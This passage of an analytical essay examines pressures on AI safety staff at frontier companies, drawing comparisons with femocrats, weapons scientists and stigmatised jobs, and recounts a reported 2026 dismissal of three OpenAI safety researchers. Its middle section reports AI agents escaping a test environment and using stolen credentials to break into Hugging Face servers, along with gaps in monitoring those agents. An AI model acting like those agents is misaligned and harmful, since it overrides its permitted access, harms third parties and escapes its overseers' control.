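The comparison works well for pressure inside a company, because sustainability managers also have to persuade colleagues whose success depends on sales. It is much weaker for pressure from outside. These studies concentrate on how managers saw themselves, not on how environmental activists treated them. Climate campaigners are also rarely the managers' friends, so their contempt may be easier to ignore. Finally, sustainability managers do not usually help make the polluting product, whereas some safety work makes an AI model more capable.

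### Feminist officials in Australia

Feminists who took jobs in the Australian government, known as femocrats (short for "feminist bureaucrats"), had to answer to a movement as well as an employer. Hester Eisenstein told their story in *Inside Agitators* (Temple University Press, 1996), which covers the period from 1973, when the Labor government invited feminists to enter government, into the 1990s. She drew on first-hand accounts and had been a femocrat herself, with posts in an equal opportunity office and an education department in New South Wales.

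"Mandarins or Missionaries?" is a chapter on the officials' accountability to the women's movement. Officials who acted like mandarins, serving the government of the day, could disappoint the movement, while those who acted like missionaries, trying to convert the government, could alarm their department. Safety staff face a similar choice when activists want them to blow the whistle and managers want them to be team players.

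Some on the left regarded the femocrats' jobs as a trap. Green Left's *and ain't i a woman?*, a column in an Australian socialist newspaper, relays Verity Burgmann's suggestion that the government had hamstrung the women's movement by co-opting its leaders and granting a few concessions. Remmelt Ellen and other critics make a similar argument about AI companies.

The femocrats also helped to put child care and domestic violence on the political agenda, and Green Left credits them with gains in equal pay and abortion rights. But it argues that they could achieve this only because a mass movement backed them. Eva Cox, a policy adviser for the Women's Electoral Lobby, recalled that most of them had known that working through the bureaucracy "could only achieve limited objectives". Those modest expectations may have made the movement's disappointment easier to tolerate.

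According to La Vie des idées (2011), Lee Ann Banaszak interviewed about 40 feminists who had worked in the American federal government since the 1960s and found that they fought for women's causes inside and outside the state at the same time. Safety staff who sign public letters asking for AI to slow down are doing something similar.

The femocrats are probably the closest of the three comparisons, since they came from the movement that judged them. But the Australian government had invited them in to advance some of the movement's aims. AI companies hire safety staff to make their products safer, and protest groups don't want many of those products to exist. The femocrats also had no equity in their employer, so critics had less reason to suspect that money explained their optimism. The evidence is also limited, because Eisenstein was writing partly about former colleagues and Green Left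 sided with activists who thought mass protest mattered more than jobs in government.

### Nuclear weapons scientists

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson was an anti-nuclear activist in San Francisco in the 1980s. A school debate with a weapons scientist from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory impressed him so much that he moved to Livermore in 1987 to study the laboratory's staff, according to MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture*. Secrecy kept him from watching the scientists at work, so he relied on interviews for his 1996 book, *Nuclear Rites*, according to Yee's (1998) review. He also wrote about the protesters and printed comments on the book by nine of its subjects, including laboratory workers, church leaders and activists.

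Gusterson found the scientists less hardline than a protester might have imagined. Three-quarters were active Christians, and a surprising number were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War. Some suffered greatly when churches attacked the laboratory in the 1980s. MIT News describes these as local churches, while Yee writes that the churches in Livermore took a very different position from their national organisations. Both could be true if the attacks came from elsewhere in the region. A scientist might then have heard the national church condemn the work and still found a friendly congregation in Livermore.

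Most of the scientists seem to have felt little conflict. Gusterson told Guernica that they saw little difficulty in being Christians who designed weapons of mass destruction, and were quite sure nobody would ever use the weapons. Robert Lifton, an anti-nuclear psychiatrist, regarded this certainty as denial. He may have been right, but the scientists could point out that no country had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

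The laboratory helped to produce this confidence. Gusterson wrote, in a passage of the book quoted by the Los Alamos Study Group, that it moulded its employees' fears, joys and excitements as well as their beliefs. Elmore says something similar about AI companies. But not everyone changed in the same way. Donald King, an administrator, quit and joined the anti-nuclear movement. He thought most employees had taken their jobs because they needed work and the pay was good. MIT Technology Review describes another man who could talk about weapons as technically as anyone. He felt physically frail when faced with a real explosion, and eventually stopped working on weapons.

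This comparison fails in an important way, because most weapons scientists were under pressure from only one side. They didn't share the protesters' beliefs, and their colleagues had no reason to see them as obstacles. They resemble confident capabilities engineers more than they resemble Evan Hubinger, who fears that AI could kill everyone. Secrecy also kept them from discussing their work in detail, even with their families, whereas many safety staff publish papers and argue with critics online.

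Livermore is still a useful contrast. Protesters stood at its gates and churches condemned it, yet most of its scientists apparently stayed untroubled while their colleagues agreed with them. This fits the idea that outside criticism hurts more when people already share some of the critics' beliefs. But the scientists' pay, research freedom and security clearances could also explain why they stayed.

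### When the pressures weaken or cancel

The pressures lose much of their force when critics and managers want the same thing. If Demis Hassabis had made the conditional promise to stop that Michaël Trazzi wanted, Google DeepMind's safety staff could have repeated it to protesters and product colleagues without offending either. In the worked example, a staff member does better by criticizing the company publicly than by staying silent once the penalty for criticism inside the company falls below 3. Something like this may explain why Hubinger and Samuel Marks could agree publicly with so much of Jacob Coxon's criticism and remain at Anthropic.

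If a company agrees with its critics only in words, that may not ease the pressure on its safety staff. Many critics suspect safety-washing, so a chief executive who warns about extinction and then launches on schedule could make things worse for them, because they would seem to be helping the company look more careful than it is. Delaying the launch would be more convincing. Even then, protesters could keep chanting at employees to quit, although the company and its critics agreed on slowing down.

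Outside criticism can also help safety staff at work if it targets the company's decisions rather than the staff's character. The femocrats had more influence because a movement was making demands that the government couldn't ignore. Some of the AI ethics workers whom Rakova and colleagues interviewed used the prospect of bad press to gain influence in the same way. A safety researcher who wants to delay a launch may welcome a protest outside, provided colleagues don't suspect the researcher of inviting it.

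Allies inside the company also help. CGO Insights advises tempered radicals to look for colleagues who are also hiding their commitments. After Donaldson's complaint, several of the men told her that they had hated the shouting matches too. The July 2026 letter about slowing down automated AI development suggests that frontier AI companies have many such people. A safety researcher who knows that the product manager in the meeting signed it can raise an objection without seeming to speak for outside activists.

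## The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Two of the three believed they had lost their jobs because of how they talked to outside safety groups. OpenAI rejects that explanation. The case is still the best-documented example of a frontier company distrusting safety staff with close outside ties, because both sides argued about it in public.

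### From the break-in to the dismissals

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They were looking for information they needed to finish a task.

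Two OpenAI employees had warned executives months earlier that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account is third-hand, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports it from a letter by members of Congress, who took it from The New York Times. In October, OpenAI ran its new monitoring system on records of the incident, and the system flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. An attack is easier to catch after it has happened, but the result suggests that the employees' warning had merit.

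After the break-in, OpenAI let researchers from METR and from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine its internal records. They had six days, which critics said was too short. Korbak and Balesni both worked on the investigation, Korbak as METR's technical contact. METR published a detailed report in late August.

On 1 September, the technology news outlet The Information published an article, apparently based on leaked details, about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that might make the model harder to monitor. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators continuing access to the company, similar to an employee's. At the end of the month, OpenAI alerted more than 100 organisations to misbehaviour by its agents, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026).

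OpenAI dismissed the three researchers that week, and the Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. On 8 October the researchers published a letter to the groups that oversee safety at OpenAI, along with separate posts on X. The company responded the next day.

### What each side says

OpenAI gave the same public reason for all three dismissals. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its rules on handling information (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). In its statement of 9 October, OpenAI said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not describe any of the violations or connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face.

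The researchers gave more detail, and each reported hearing a different reason.

| | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's answer | What OpenAI has not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the rules as they stood | Which conversations it objected to |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, with a hint that he had leaked intellectual property | He never shared any, and he removed sensitive details from documents before passing them on | What it thinks he shared, and with whom |
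| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting and opened a sensitive email by accident | Whether it disputes her explanation |

Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. Nobody gave him examples or put anything in writing, so outsiders have only his memory of the conversation. Even if his memory is accurate, the head of safety may have told him only part of the reason.

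More people could confirm or deny Balesni's account. Korbak and colleagues write in their letter that he discussed his work on industry-wide monitoring commitments with board members and senior executives, and checked in with his managers throughout. If those people knew what he was sending to other organisations, OpenAI would struggle to call it a breach. But they may have known about the project without seeing every document.

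Wang says she asked the IT department to remove her access to the executive's inbox once she no longer needed it, and that IT failed to do so. She says the executive's messages appeared among her own, and that she told the executive within minutes of clicking on a sensitive one. Her account should be the easiest to check, because both the request and the report should have left dated records. The reason OpenAI gave her has nothing to do with outside safety groups, so suspicion of outside ties explains her dismissal less well than Korbak's or Balesni's.

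OpenAI also told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). If so, each of them may have answered only one of several complaints, and could hardly have answered any that OpenAI never told them about.

According to reporting in late October, OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones before dismissing them and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. The company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). Bloomberg had reported earlier that some of the information at issue concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.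 The three maintain that they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

The Signal reports fit Balesni's memory of a hint about intellectual property, but not what Wang says she was told. Disappearing messages are also ambiguous evidence, because someone passing on secrets would want them, but so would someone who likes privacy. An innocent person can't use deleted messages to prove their innocence.

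### How outside contact became suspicious

Korbak couldn't have done his job without talking to METR. An evaluator investigating an accident has to decide whether the company is hiding anything, and the company's technical contact has to give answers that an expert will believe. Korbak and colleagues argue that the two sides needed close communication to build this trust. But a manager worried about leaks might see an employee on very good terms with an organisation that was about to publish criticism of the company.

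The rules were also incomplete. Korbak and colleagues describe the investigation as unprecedented and say that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time". OpenAI says the three violated "clear policies". Both claims can be true, because a company can have a clear rule against sharing confidential information but no clear rule about what counts as confidential when an invited investigator asks. Suppose an evaluator asks how a testing environment was connected to the internet when the agents escaped. A full answer would reveal something about the company's infrastructure, but a refusal could make the investigation useless. Someone has to decide on the spot, and a reviewer who reads the messages two months later may disagree.

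Greenblatt worked at Redwood, one of the two organisations OpenAI had asked to examine the break-in, so OpenAI had approved some contact between its staff and Redwood. Whether a conversation was proper therefore depended on more than which organisation was involved. Nolan observed that OpenAI was distinguishing between approved and unapproved sharing just as the industry was slowly letting outside safety groups in.

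Leaks make people with outside ties look more suspicious. Suppose 1,000 employees know a secret, 50 of them regularly talk to outside safety groups, and each of those 50 is ten times as likely to leak it as each of the other 950. If one person leaks the secret, the chance that it was one of the 50 is 500 in 1,450, or about 34%. The leaker is still more likely to be someone else, and the chance that any particular one of the 50 did it is only about 0.7%. But investigators who start with the most likely suspects will start with those 50, even though at least 49 of them are innocent. This hypothetical example shows only how safety staff could attract suspicion without having done anything wrong, and OpenAI may have had much more specific evidence.

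Korbak and colleagues deny being the source for The Information's article. They say they had no motive, because the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for models that are hard to monitor. A suspicious manager could argue the opposite, that people alarmed by such a model had a reason to publicize it. Safety staff's known opinions can therefore draw more suspicion to them than to an engineer with no opinions about monitoring.

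Rumours made matters worse. Korbak and colleagues mention an allegation about a memo shared at board level. OpenAI had never raised it with them, and they believe it rests on a mistake. Wang wrote that people inside the company were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit them. OpenAI may have kept the details private for ordinary reasons. Employers rarely discuss individual dismissals, partly to protect the people dismissed, and explaining what leaked could reveal the secret again. But former colleagues who hear a rumour and an official denial can't check either, so they have to guess what would get them dismissed too.

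OpenAI still had good reasons to guard its secrets. Details of a model's design could help a competitor catch up, and those about the company's infrastructure could help an attacker break in. For these reasons, many people who worry about AI want the companies to have stronger security. A company can't let every employee decide which secrets are safe to share, however good their intentions. Most companies would discipline an employee who read an executive's confidential email, unless it was an accident of the kind Wang describes.

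OpenAI had other reasons to be nervous that autumn. Free Press Journal reported the arrest of an engineer at the company for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and no public evidence connects the case to the three researchers.

### Loyalty in the letter

In their letter, Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI's mission was central to their lives and that they are "immensely proud" to have been on the team. They count the Hugging Face investigation and the work with outside auditors among their proudest achievements. They express the "utmost respect" for their former colleagues and end by saying that OpenAI is nothing without its people, a slogan employees posted in November 2023 when they wanted Altman back.

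The three seem close to what Meyerson and Scully call tempered radicals. The work they were proudest of exposed one of OpenAI's worst failures, and they wanted more of it, but they didn't tell anyone to quit or ask the company to stop building AI. Some activists would still see them as collaborators whose good name made OpenAI look careful, and a suspicious colleague might see them as disloyal.

Their three recommendations were also fairly moderate. They wanted OpenAI to let outside auditors work inside the company, as it had promised, to keep its most advanced models open to monitoring, and to let safety researchers talk freely with outside experts under clear rules. The second could put OpenAI at a disadvantage. They believe frontier companies should not go ahead with developments that make models harder to monitor, so OpenAI might have to give up a more powerful design even if its competitors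 went ahead.

OpenAI agreed with all three recommendations. In an internal memo that NPR obtained from the company, an unnamed research leader said OpenAI "strongly" agreed. The memo went to staff on 7 October, the day before the researchers published their letter. In public, the two sides disagreed mostly about whether the three researchers could be trusted rather than about what OpenAI should do, and agreeing on the policy didn't help the researchers.

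The researchers were angrier on X than in their letter. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests, and called the official reason a pretext. Wang told employees that unless they took a stand, the three would not be the last to be fired. The difference in tone may be partly due to the readers. The letter was addressed to committees that could still influence OpenAI, and the researchers asked the company to share it widely among the staff, so they had good reason to sound loyal. Their loyalty could still have been sincere, since people can be proud of a workplace and furious about how it dismissed them.

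### Reactions

As soon as the news broke, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote that OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers and asked what it was hiding. On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman. They wanted a promise that OpenAI would not dismiss employees for sharing safety information, and asked it to keep its most capable models on hold until there was independent oversight. They also asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They requested answers by 13 November.

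Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI, was more cautious. He said Californian law generally protects whistleblowers who go to the government, the police or someone within their own company, but not those who go to private organisations or the press. He knew of no law that would protect disclosures to an outside safety group, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He also said a dismissal can be legal and still wrong, and he would not judge this one until more facts came out.

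The label "whistleblowers" is also awkward because the three deny having disclosed anything they shouldn't have. A whistleblower usually admits to passing on information and argues that the public needed it, whereas Korbak and Balesni say they were doing their jobs. Casar's description may have won them sympathy in Congress, but it also makes them sound more rebellious than they say they were.

METR declined to comment to NPR. Defending Korbak could have annoyed the company METR was evaluating, and criticising him could have made other employees less willing to talk to its researchers.

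The reaction inside OpenAI is harder to judge. Forlini reported debate within the company as well as on social media. The claim that colleagues had become afraid to speak comes mainly from the three researchers, who had left the company but presumably still had friends there. The research leader's memo assured staff that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. That might reassure employees who trusted the company, but those who believed Korbak would probably want to see the new rules first.

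The organisers of the October rally at OpenAI's headquarters were campaigning for a freeze on AI development, not for the dismissed researchers. Activists who want everyone to leave OpenAI have little reason to campaign for three people to return, but they could easily use the case as an argument. Holly Elmore had warned that safety staff would not change the companies, and a critic who agrees could say that OpenAI tolerated these researchers only until they became inconvenient. A defender of safety jobs could reply that OpenAI would not have bothered to dismiss researchers who had no influence.

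Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR, but that has not happened so far. In late October, METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which reported gaps in how OpenAI had been monitoring its own AI agents. The following month, METR began its assessments from inside the company.

This is good evidence that OpenAI still accepts outside scrutiny, but it doesn't show that individual employees feel free to take part. A formal programme may even make informal contact look worse, because a manager could wonder why a researcher needs to message someone at METR outside work hours when the two organisations already hold official meetings.

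### The dismissals of April 2024

Wang wrote that the three were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out in suspicious circumstances. *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, by Woo and Palazzolo, reported that the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team. Izmailov worked on reasoning and had also spent time on safety. Silicon UK reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation, but nobody outside the company knew what the two had allegedly leaked.

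Journalists filled the gap with what they knew about the men's connections. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman five months earlier. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* added that he had ties to effective altruism, but acknowledged that nobody knew whether this was related to his dismissal. It also speculated that the leak concerned Q*, a secret OpenAI project, partly because the two researchers' profile seemed to fit. Guesses like this, based on what people work on and whom they know, make safety staff easy to suspect.

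Two months later, Aschenbrenner said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that the supposed leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI. He said he had removed anything sensitive before sending it to three outside researchers for feedback, and that sharing documents like this was normal at OpenAI at the time. He believed he would have received only a warning if he had not earlier complained to board members about the company's security. OpenAI denied that his complaints had led to his dismissal. The blogger thezvi cautioned in *OpenAI #8* that the details came from Aschenbrenner himself.

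Aschenbrenner's defence closely resembles Balesni's. Both men say they took out the sensitive parts and followed the customs of the time, and in both cases OpenAI says it was protecting information, not punishing dissent. If Aschenbrenner's account is right, OpenAI's staff had already been warned in 2024 that they could be dismissed for customary sharing, but if OpenAI's is right, the rule was always stricter than some researchers believed. Either way, safety staff and their managers still seem to have disagreed about the rule more than two years later.

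Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, however, worked on research, and neither was OpenAI's appointed contact for an outside investigation. Their dismissals also attracted much less official attention than those in 2026, when the researchers published a joint letter a week after the news broke, OpenAI responded within a day, and members of Congress demanded answers by the end of the month.

Five dismissals are too few to show that OpenAI treats safety staff more harshly than others. A fair comparison would require knowing how many employees the company has dismissed for mishandling information, how many of them worked on safety, and how often people in each kind of job have to share information with outsiders. If safety staff share information with outsiders ten times as often as product engineers do, they could break the same rules and lose their jobs more often even if managers treated everyone alike.

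## Effects on identity and friendships

Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote warmly about OpenAI soon after it dismissed them. People can think that a company is dangerous, or that it has treated them badly, and still feel that they belong there. In stigmatised jobs, someone may also be sure the work is worth doing but find that old friends would rather not hear about it.

Nobody has surveyed safety staff about how pressure from activists or colleagues affects their identity and friendships. The direct evidence is a handful of first-person accounts, mostly from people who had just joined or left a company. There is much more research on other stigmatised jobs.

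### How people in stigmatised jobs see themselves

Sociologists use "dirty work", a term Everett Hughes proposed in 1951, for jobs that people consider physically dirty (collecting rubbish), socially dirty (guarding prisoners) or morally dirty (doing something that many people think is wrong). Safety staff face the moral kind. *Providers’ experiences with abortion care* (Dempsey, Callaghan and Higgins, 2024) reports that researchers believe the moral kind does the most damage.

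Research mostly finds that people in stigmatized jobs don't think badly of themselves. Ashforth and Kreiner (1999), in *How can you do it?*, argued that this is because stigma encourages co-workers to form a strong group culture, which gives them ways of thinking about the job that protect their self-respect.

Some of these ways of thinking change what the job means to workers. They can reframe it as honourable, recalibrate the standards by which they judge it, or refocus on the parts nobody objects to. For example, a safety researcher at an AI company might reframe the job as protecting the public from the company's own models, recalibrate by valuing the discovery of one dangerous flaw above months of routine work, and refocus by thinking about published research instead of the next launch.

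Workers may also dismiss critics as ignorant or malicious, listen more to people who admire the work, and compare themselves with others whose jobs seem worse. For example, a safety researcher at Anthropic could look down on OpenAI, and one at OpenAI could look down on engineers who never think about safety.

These habits would also protect someone whose work really was harmful, so they don't show whether the critics are wrong. According to *Moral or Dirty Leadership*, a study of Dutch consultancies, Ashforth and Kreiner later suggested that some responses suit moral stigma better than others. Changing the meaning of the job seems to suit it well.

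High pay and status don't rule out stigma. In *Contextualizing Dirty Work*, Ashforth and Kreiner give defence lawyers and lobbyists as examples of prestigious dirty workers, and note that a "critical mass" of disapproving observers is enough to stigmatise an occupation. A researcher whose friends all belonged to the AI safety community might feel stigmatised by their disapproval even if most of the public had no opinion of AI safety staff.

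The same act can also look clean or dirty depending on who does it. In one hospital, the morgue attendant always took off his bloodstained gown before entering the staff cafeteria, but surgeons often kept theirs on. Ashforth and Kreiner suggest that the attendant's gown made people think of death, while the surgeons' made them think of saving lives. Similarly, an alignment paper might look like a public service if a university published it but like safety-washing if OpenAI did.

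A job's reputation can change while someone holds it, as investment banking's did after the financial crisis of 2007–09. In 2016 Holly Elmore wanted safety-minded people to join OpenAI, but by 2025 she wanted them all to leave. Someone who worked there throughout could have lost her approval.

### When colleagues also disapprove

Group support is central to Ashforth and Kreiner's explanation, but safety staff can't always count on it. In abortion care, colleagues can give or withhold this support. Dempsey and colleagues reviewed 106 studies covering 4,250 abortion providers in 28 countries and found that most were proud of their work. One American provider said that "the most sustaining thing is probably the other people I work with". Others valued being able to discuss upsetting cases without fear of judgement.

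Other providers, in Mexico, South Africa, Britain and the United States, described hostile workplaces, and some had heard colleagues call them "baby killers". Some hid the work from colleagues. Others did it openly but hid their emotions, or hid their religious faith because colleagues might ask how they could reconcile it with the job. In several countries, many staff refused to take part, which left a few people to handle every case and made some of them feel isolated or trapped.

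Product colleagues usually complain about delay and are unlikely to call a safety researcher a killer. Their complaints are less hurtful, but can still make them poor confidants. If a researcher tells a product manager that a friend called the job a betrayal, the manager may be kind but then ask why anyone listens to people like that. If the researcher complains to the friend about a bad meeting with the manager, the friend may say it's time to quit. Both are offering sympathy, but neither helps the researcher keep both relationships.

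A safety researcher's most obvious source of support is their own team. For *Normalizing dirty work*, Ashforth, Kreiner and colleagues interviewed managers in 18 stigmatised occupations and found that "social buffers", supportive circles of people who understand the job, were one of four ways of dealing with stigma. A safety team can be such a buffer, but only while it stays together. When OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in 2024, some members could continue similar research elsewhere in the company, but without the same group around them.

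Another obstacle is that critics object to the employer rather than the occupation. An alignment researcher at a university may do much the same work as one at OpenAI without being called a collaborator. Safety researchers therefore have less reason to defend one another than undertakers do, and those outside the companies may be among the critics.

In *Dirty work as seriality* (2016), Jensen and Sandström studied people in a similar position. They interviewed ten employees of a Swedish arms company and two Swedish pornography companies, twice each. Most had jobs, such as bookkeeping, IT or marketing, that would have attracted no disapproval elsewhere. The employees got very little help from one another in dealing with the stigma. When asked whether colleagues discussed it over coffee, one said the subject had never come up in all his years there. A marketing employee had learned to justify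 her employer by listening to colleagues' arguments, not by asking for advice.

Work was still a relief for these employees because nobody there held the job against them. A safety researcher with unfriendly product colleagues would lack that relief. But AI company staff seem far more willing to discuss whether their employer is doing harm, as Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks did in public. The Swedish study is also very small, and its participants were chosen as people who didn't fit the usual theory.

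Most research is on jobs that are much more heavily stigmatised than AI safety. Kreiner, Ashforth and Sluss (2006), in *Identity dynamics in occupational dirty work*, extended the theory to milder cases and to people who feel ambivalent about their jobs. AI safety is probably a milder case, since many people admire the work and even harsh critics often think capabilities work is worse.

### What safety staff say about belonging

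Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, before joining Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) wrote at length about the colleagues he was leaving. He recalled a dinner with global health staff where he could feel the weight of deciding which children's lives to save. He thought some of the staff working on farm animals might be heroes.

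Carlsmith liked the idea of working with more people who shared his focus, but he worried that Anthropic was absorbing too much of the AI safety community and that this could lead to groupthink. He expected to be substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical Anthropic employee. He planned to keep talking to people with different views of AI, though he didn't want to promise that his new colleagues would never persuade him.

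Carlsmith wrote all this before his first day, so it shows what he hoped for and feared, not how Anthropic treated him. People also tend to be generous about old colleagues in farewell posts. But he described no quarrel with his and didn't present the move as changing sides.

In the discussion of Carlsmith's post, some commenters worried that owning shares would bias safety staff. An Anthropic employee who joined the discussion thought shares had a tiny effect compared with other pressures, including their social environment, a stable and prestigious job, reluctance to hurt people's feelings, and the "inner ring dynamics" of being in the know.

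Another commenter recalled an argument that having friends and colleagues who all believe the same thing distorts a person's judgement more than owning shares does. The commenter wanted people to have an explicit plan for dealing with this, and thought the same applied to pessimists about AI.

Employees can share moral projects too. One participant, who was entitled to donation matching from Anthropic, had spent a lot of time that year helping colleagues plan their own donations. This resembles the group culture Ashforth and Kreiner describe, in which co-workers help one another find value in a job that outsiders question. An outsider in the same discussion objected that there was no point in being a rich philanthropist if the world got destroyed first.

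Mrinank Sharma's account of leaving Anthropic is much vaguer. He led the company's Safeguards Research Team until early 2026, when he resigned in a letter he shared with colleagues and then posted publicly. In *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, Landymore quotes him as writing that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He hoped to take a poetry degree and devote himself to "courageous speech".

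PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* mocks Sharma's resignation letter but mentions that he first praised Anthropic at some length. That praise suggests he left on good terms, at least officially. His complaint was about values and pressure. Journalists found the letter cryptic, and it is not good evidence that he was lonely or that colleagues or activists were hostile to him.

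Former OpenAI staff have had different experiences. Daniel Kokotajlo described losing standing among people who thought mainly about AGI safety, while Jan Leike criticized the company but parted warmly from his colleagues.

### Friends on both sides

In the San Francisco Bay Area, a safety researcher's housemate, partner or former boss may work for an organisation that criticises the researcher's employer. Company staff also have ties to funders. Carlsmith, for example, moved to Anthropic from a major funder of the AI safety community. A disagreement about Anthropic can therefore affect both a friendship and a grant application.

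Elmore says people at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation where she used to work, worried a great deal about pleasing Open Philanthropy. She came to believe that this had affected how clearly she could think. Based on her interpretation of conversations in 2023, she also accused the funder of refusing to support a pause because it served Anthropic's interests. Her accusation shows how hard it can be to trust someone's motives when friends, funders and companies overlap.

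Confidentiality makes honest conversation harder still. For example, a safety researcher might have just persuaded managers to delay a launch when a flatmate from a protest group says that safety teams never change anything. The researcher can't mention the delay, so the flatmate can't tell whether the researcher is keeping a secret or has no answer.

After the reports about the dismissed researchers' Signal chats, other employees may also worry about how their private messages with friends at outside safety groups would look to an investigator.

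People in controversial jobs learn to be careful about what they say, even without a legal duty. Some abortion providers avoid what researchers call "danger talk", sharing difficult experiences that opponents could use against abortion care. A safety researcher might likewise not tell an activist friend about a bad week at work, as friends usually would, for fear of hearing the story repeated at a protest.

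Several of Jensen and Sandström's interviewees avoided talking about their work with friends. The marketing employee at the arms company said that discussing her job would put her friendships at risk, so she didn't discuss it. Her friends called her "the gun dealer". A woman at one of the pornography companies waited a long time before telling her boyfriend where she worked, and he took it well. She preferred people to get to know her first, because after that her job could no longer change their opinion of her.

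That is harder in a community whose members know one another's employers. But the nickname may have a parallel in the Bay Area party guest's teasing of a friend about selling out. The joke may have let both of them acknowledge the disagreement without arguing about it. It may equally have been a reproach that the friend had to laugh at.

Hiding a job has drawbacks as well. Some abortion providers who told people about their work said this helped them find like-minded friends and avoid relationships with people who opposed what they did. They also no longer had to conceal something they believed in. Others found that mentioning their work ended conversations. An Australian doctor took a long time to tell close friends, who reacted worse than the doctor had expected.

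### Elmore's break with effective altruism

Elmore had been an effective altruist for about a decade and had organised the movement's activities at Harvard. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she writes that campaigning for a pause forced her to quit her job and eventually give up "all the comforts of a community I loved". She called the community "kind of my extended family" and said it had made her choose between it and doing the right thing.

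In a farewell post on the Effective Altruism Forum, she had written that people could still have a relationship with her "person to person", but that she would not defer to their positions in the movement. She would not respect their "compromised friends" or go to parties where she had to be nice to them. Nobody who worked for an AI company could be her friend, though employees could always contact her if they wanted to reveal wrongdoing or needed help leaving. She said she would take her own advice that trying to have influence from within was futile, and write effective altruists off.

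A reader who had given $30,000 to PauseAI, partly because of Elmore's posts, replied that writing off people like them was a bad idea. The donor agreed that effective altruists who were developing AI should stop, but thought it unfair to condemn the rest.

Elmore answered similar objections in another post. She argued that people who kept having to distinguish themselves from other effective altruists should ask whether the label still suited them. She said they could stay friends with people in the movement without it, and that anyone who insisted on the label wasn't a good friend. One reader replied that they had never been as deeply involved as Elmore and so found it hard to identify with her experience. Leaving might only change which website such a person reads, whereas Elmore gave up a career and much of her social life.

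Her quarrel with the movement went beyond jobs at AI companies. In an interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she said the final betrayal was LessWrong's cool response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that calls for a halt to superintelligence. She had expected people who feared AI to be delighted that the book might reach the public. She also thought the fiercest conflicts often arise between people who agree about nearly everything else, an idea close to horizontal hostility.

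The break may also have lost Elmore some sympathisers. One reader of her later post, who had worked with a member of PauseAI US on a project about lobbying Congress, said she was pushing away people who were still making up their minds. Elmore took this as a threat to withhold support. Another member of the project told her that this reader had made large personal sacrifices to work on AI risk, and suggested that Elmore was sometimes "shooting at the wrong targets". A different reader thought her anger would attract people who were already tired of the movement's manners.

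Elmore had more support on the forum than her account might suggest. One commenter pointed out that readers had upvoted several of her complaints about the movement's closeness to AI companies, giving one a score of 51. Elmore replied that younger and less involved readers often liked the idea of a pause, and that her dispute was with the core community in the Bay Area. Support from strangers would be little comfort to someone who had fallen out with people she used to see every week.

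Her posts are good evidence that a critic, like an employee, can lose friends. Doom Debates' *These Effective Altruists Betrayed Me* (2025) also reports that her protests strained some of her closest relationships in AI safety. But her posts give only her side, and they don't show how many company employees had been her friends or how those employees felt about losing her.

### How friendship changes a critic's mind

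Elmore wrote in her farewell post that she had long tried not to see effective altruists as part of the enemy "because of my history with you". This is the clearest first-person account of a critic whose friendships held her back, though they eventually stopped doing so.

Carlsmith's reasoning about his move to Anthropic shows how friendships can make working at AI companies easier to justify. One objection to the move was that nobody should work for an organisation that does more harm than good. He thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, but he also had a strong intuition that some people he knew were right to work on safety at companies he considered worse. He felt the same about acquaintances at Anthropic, including Hubinger. He argued that if that intuition was reliable, the objection couldn't be decisive.

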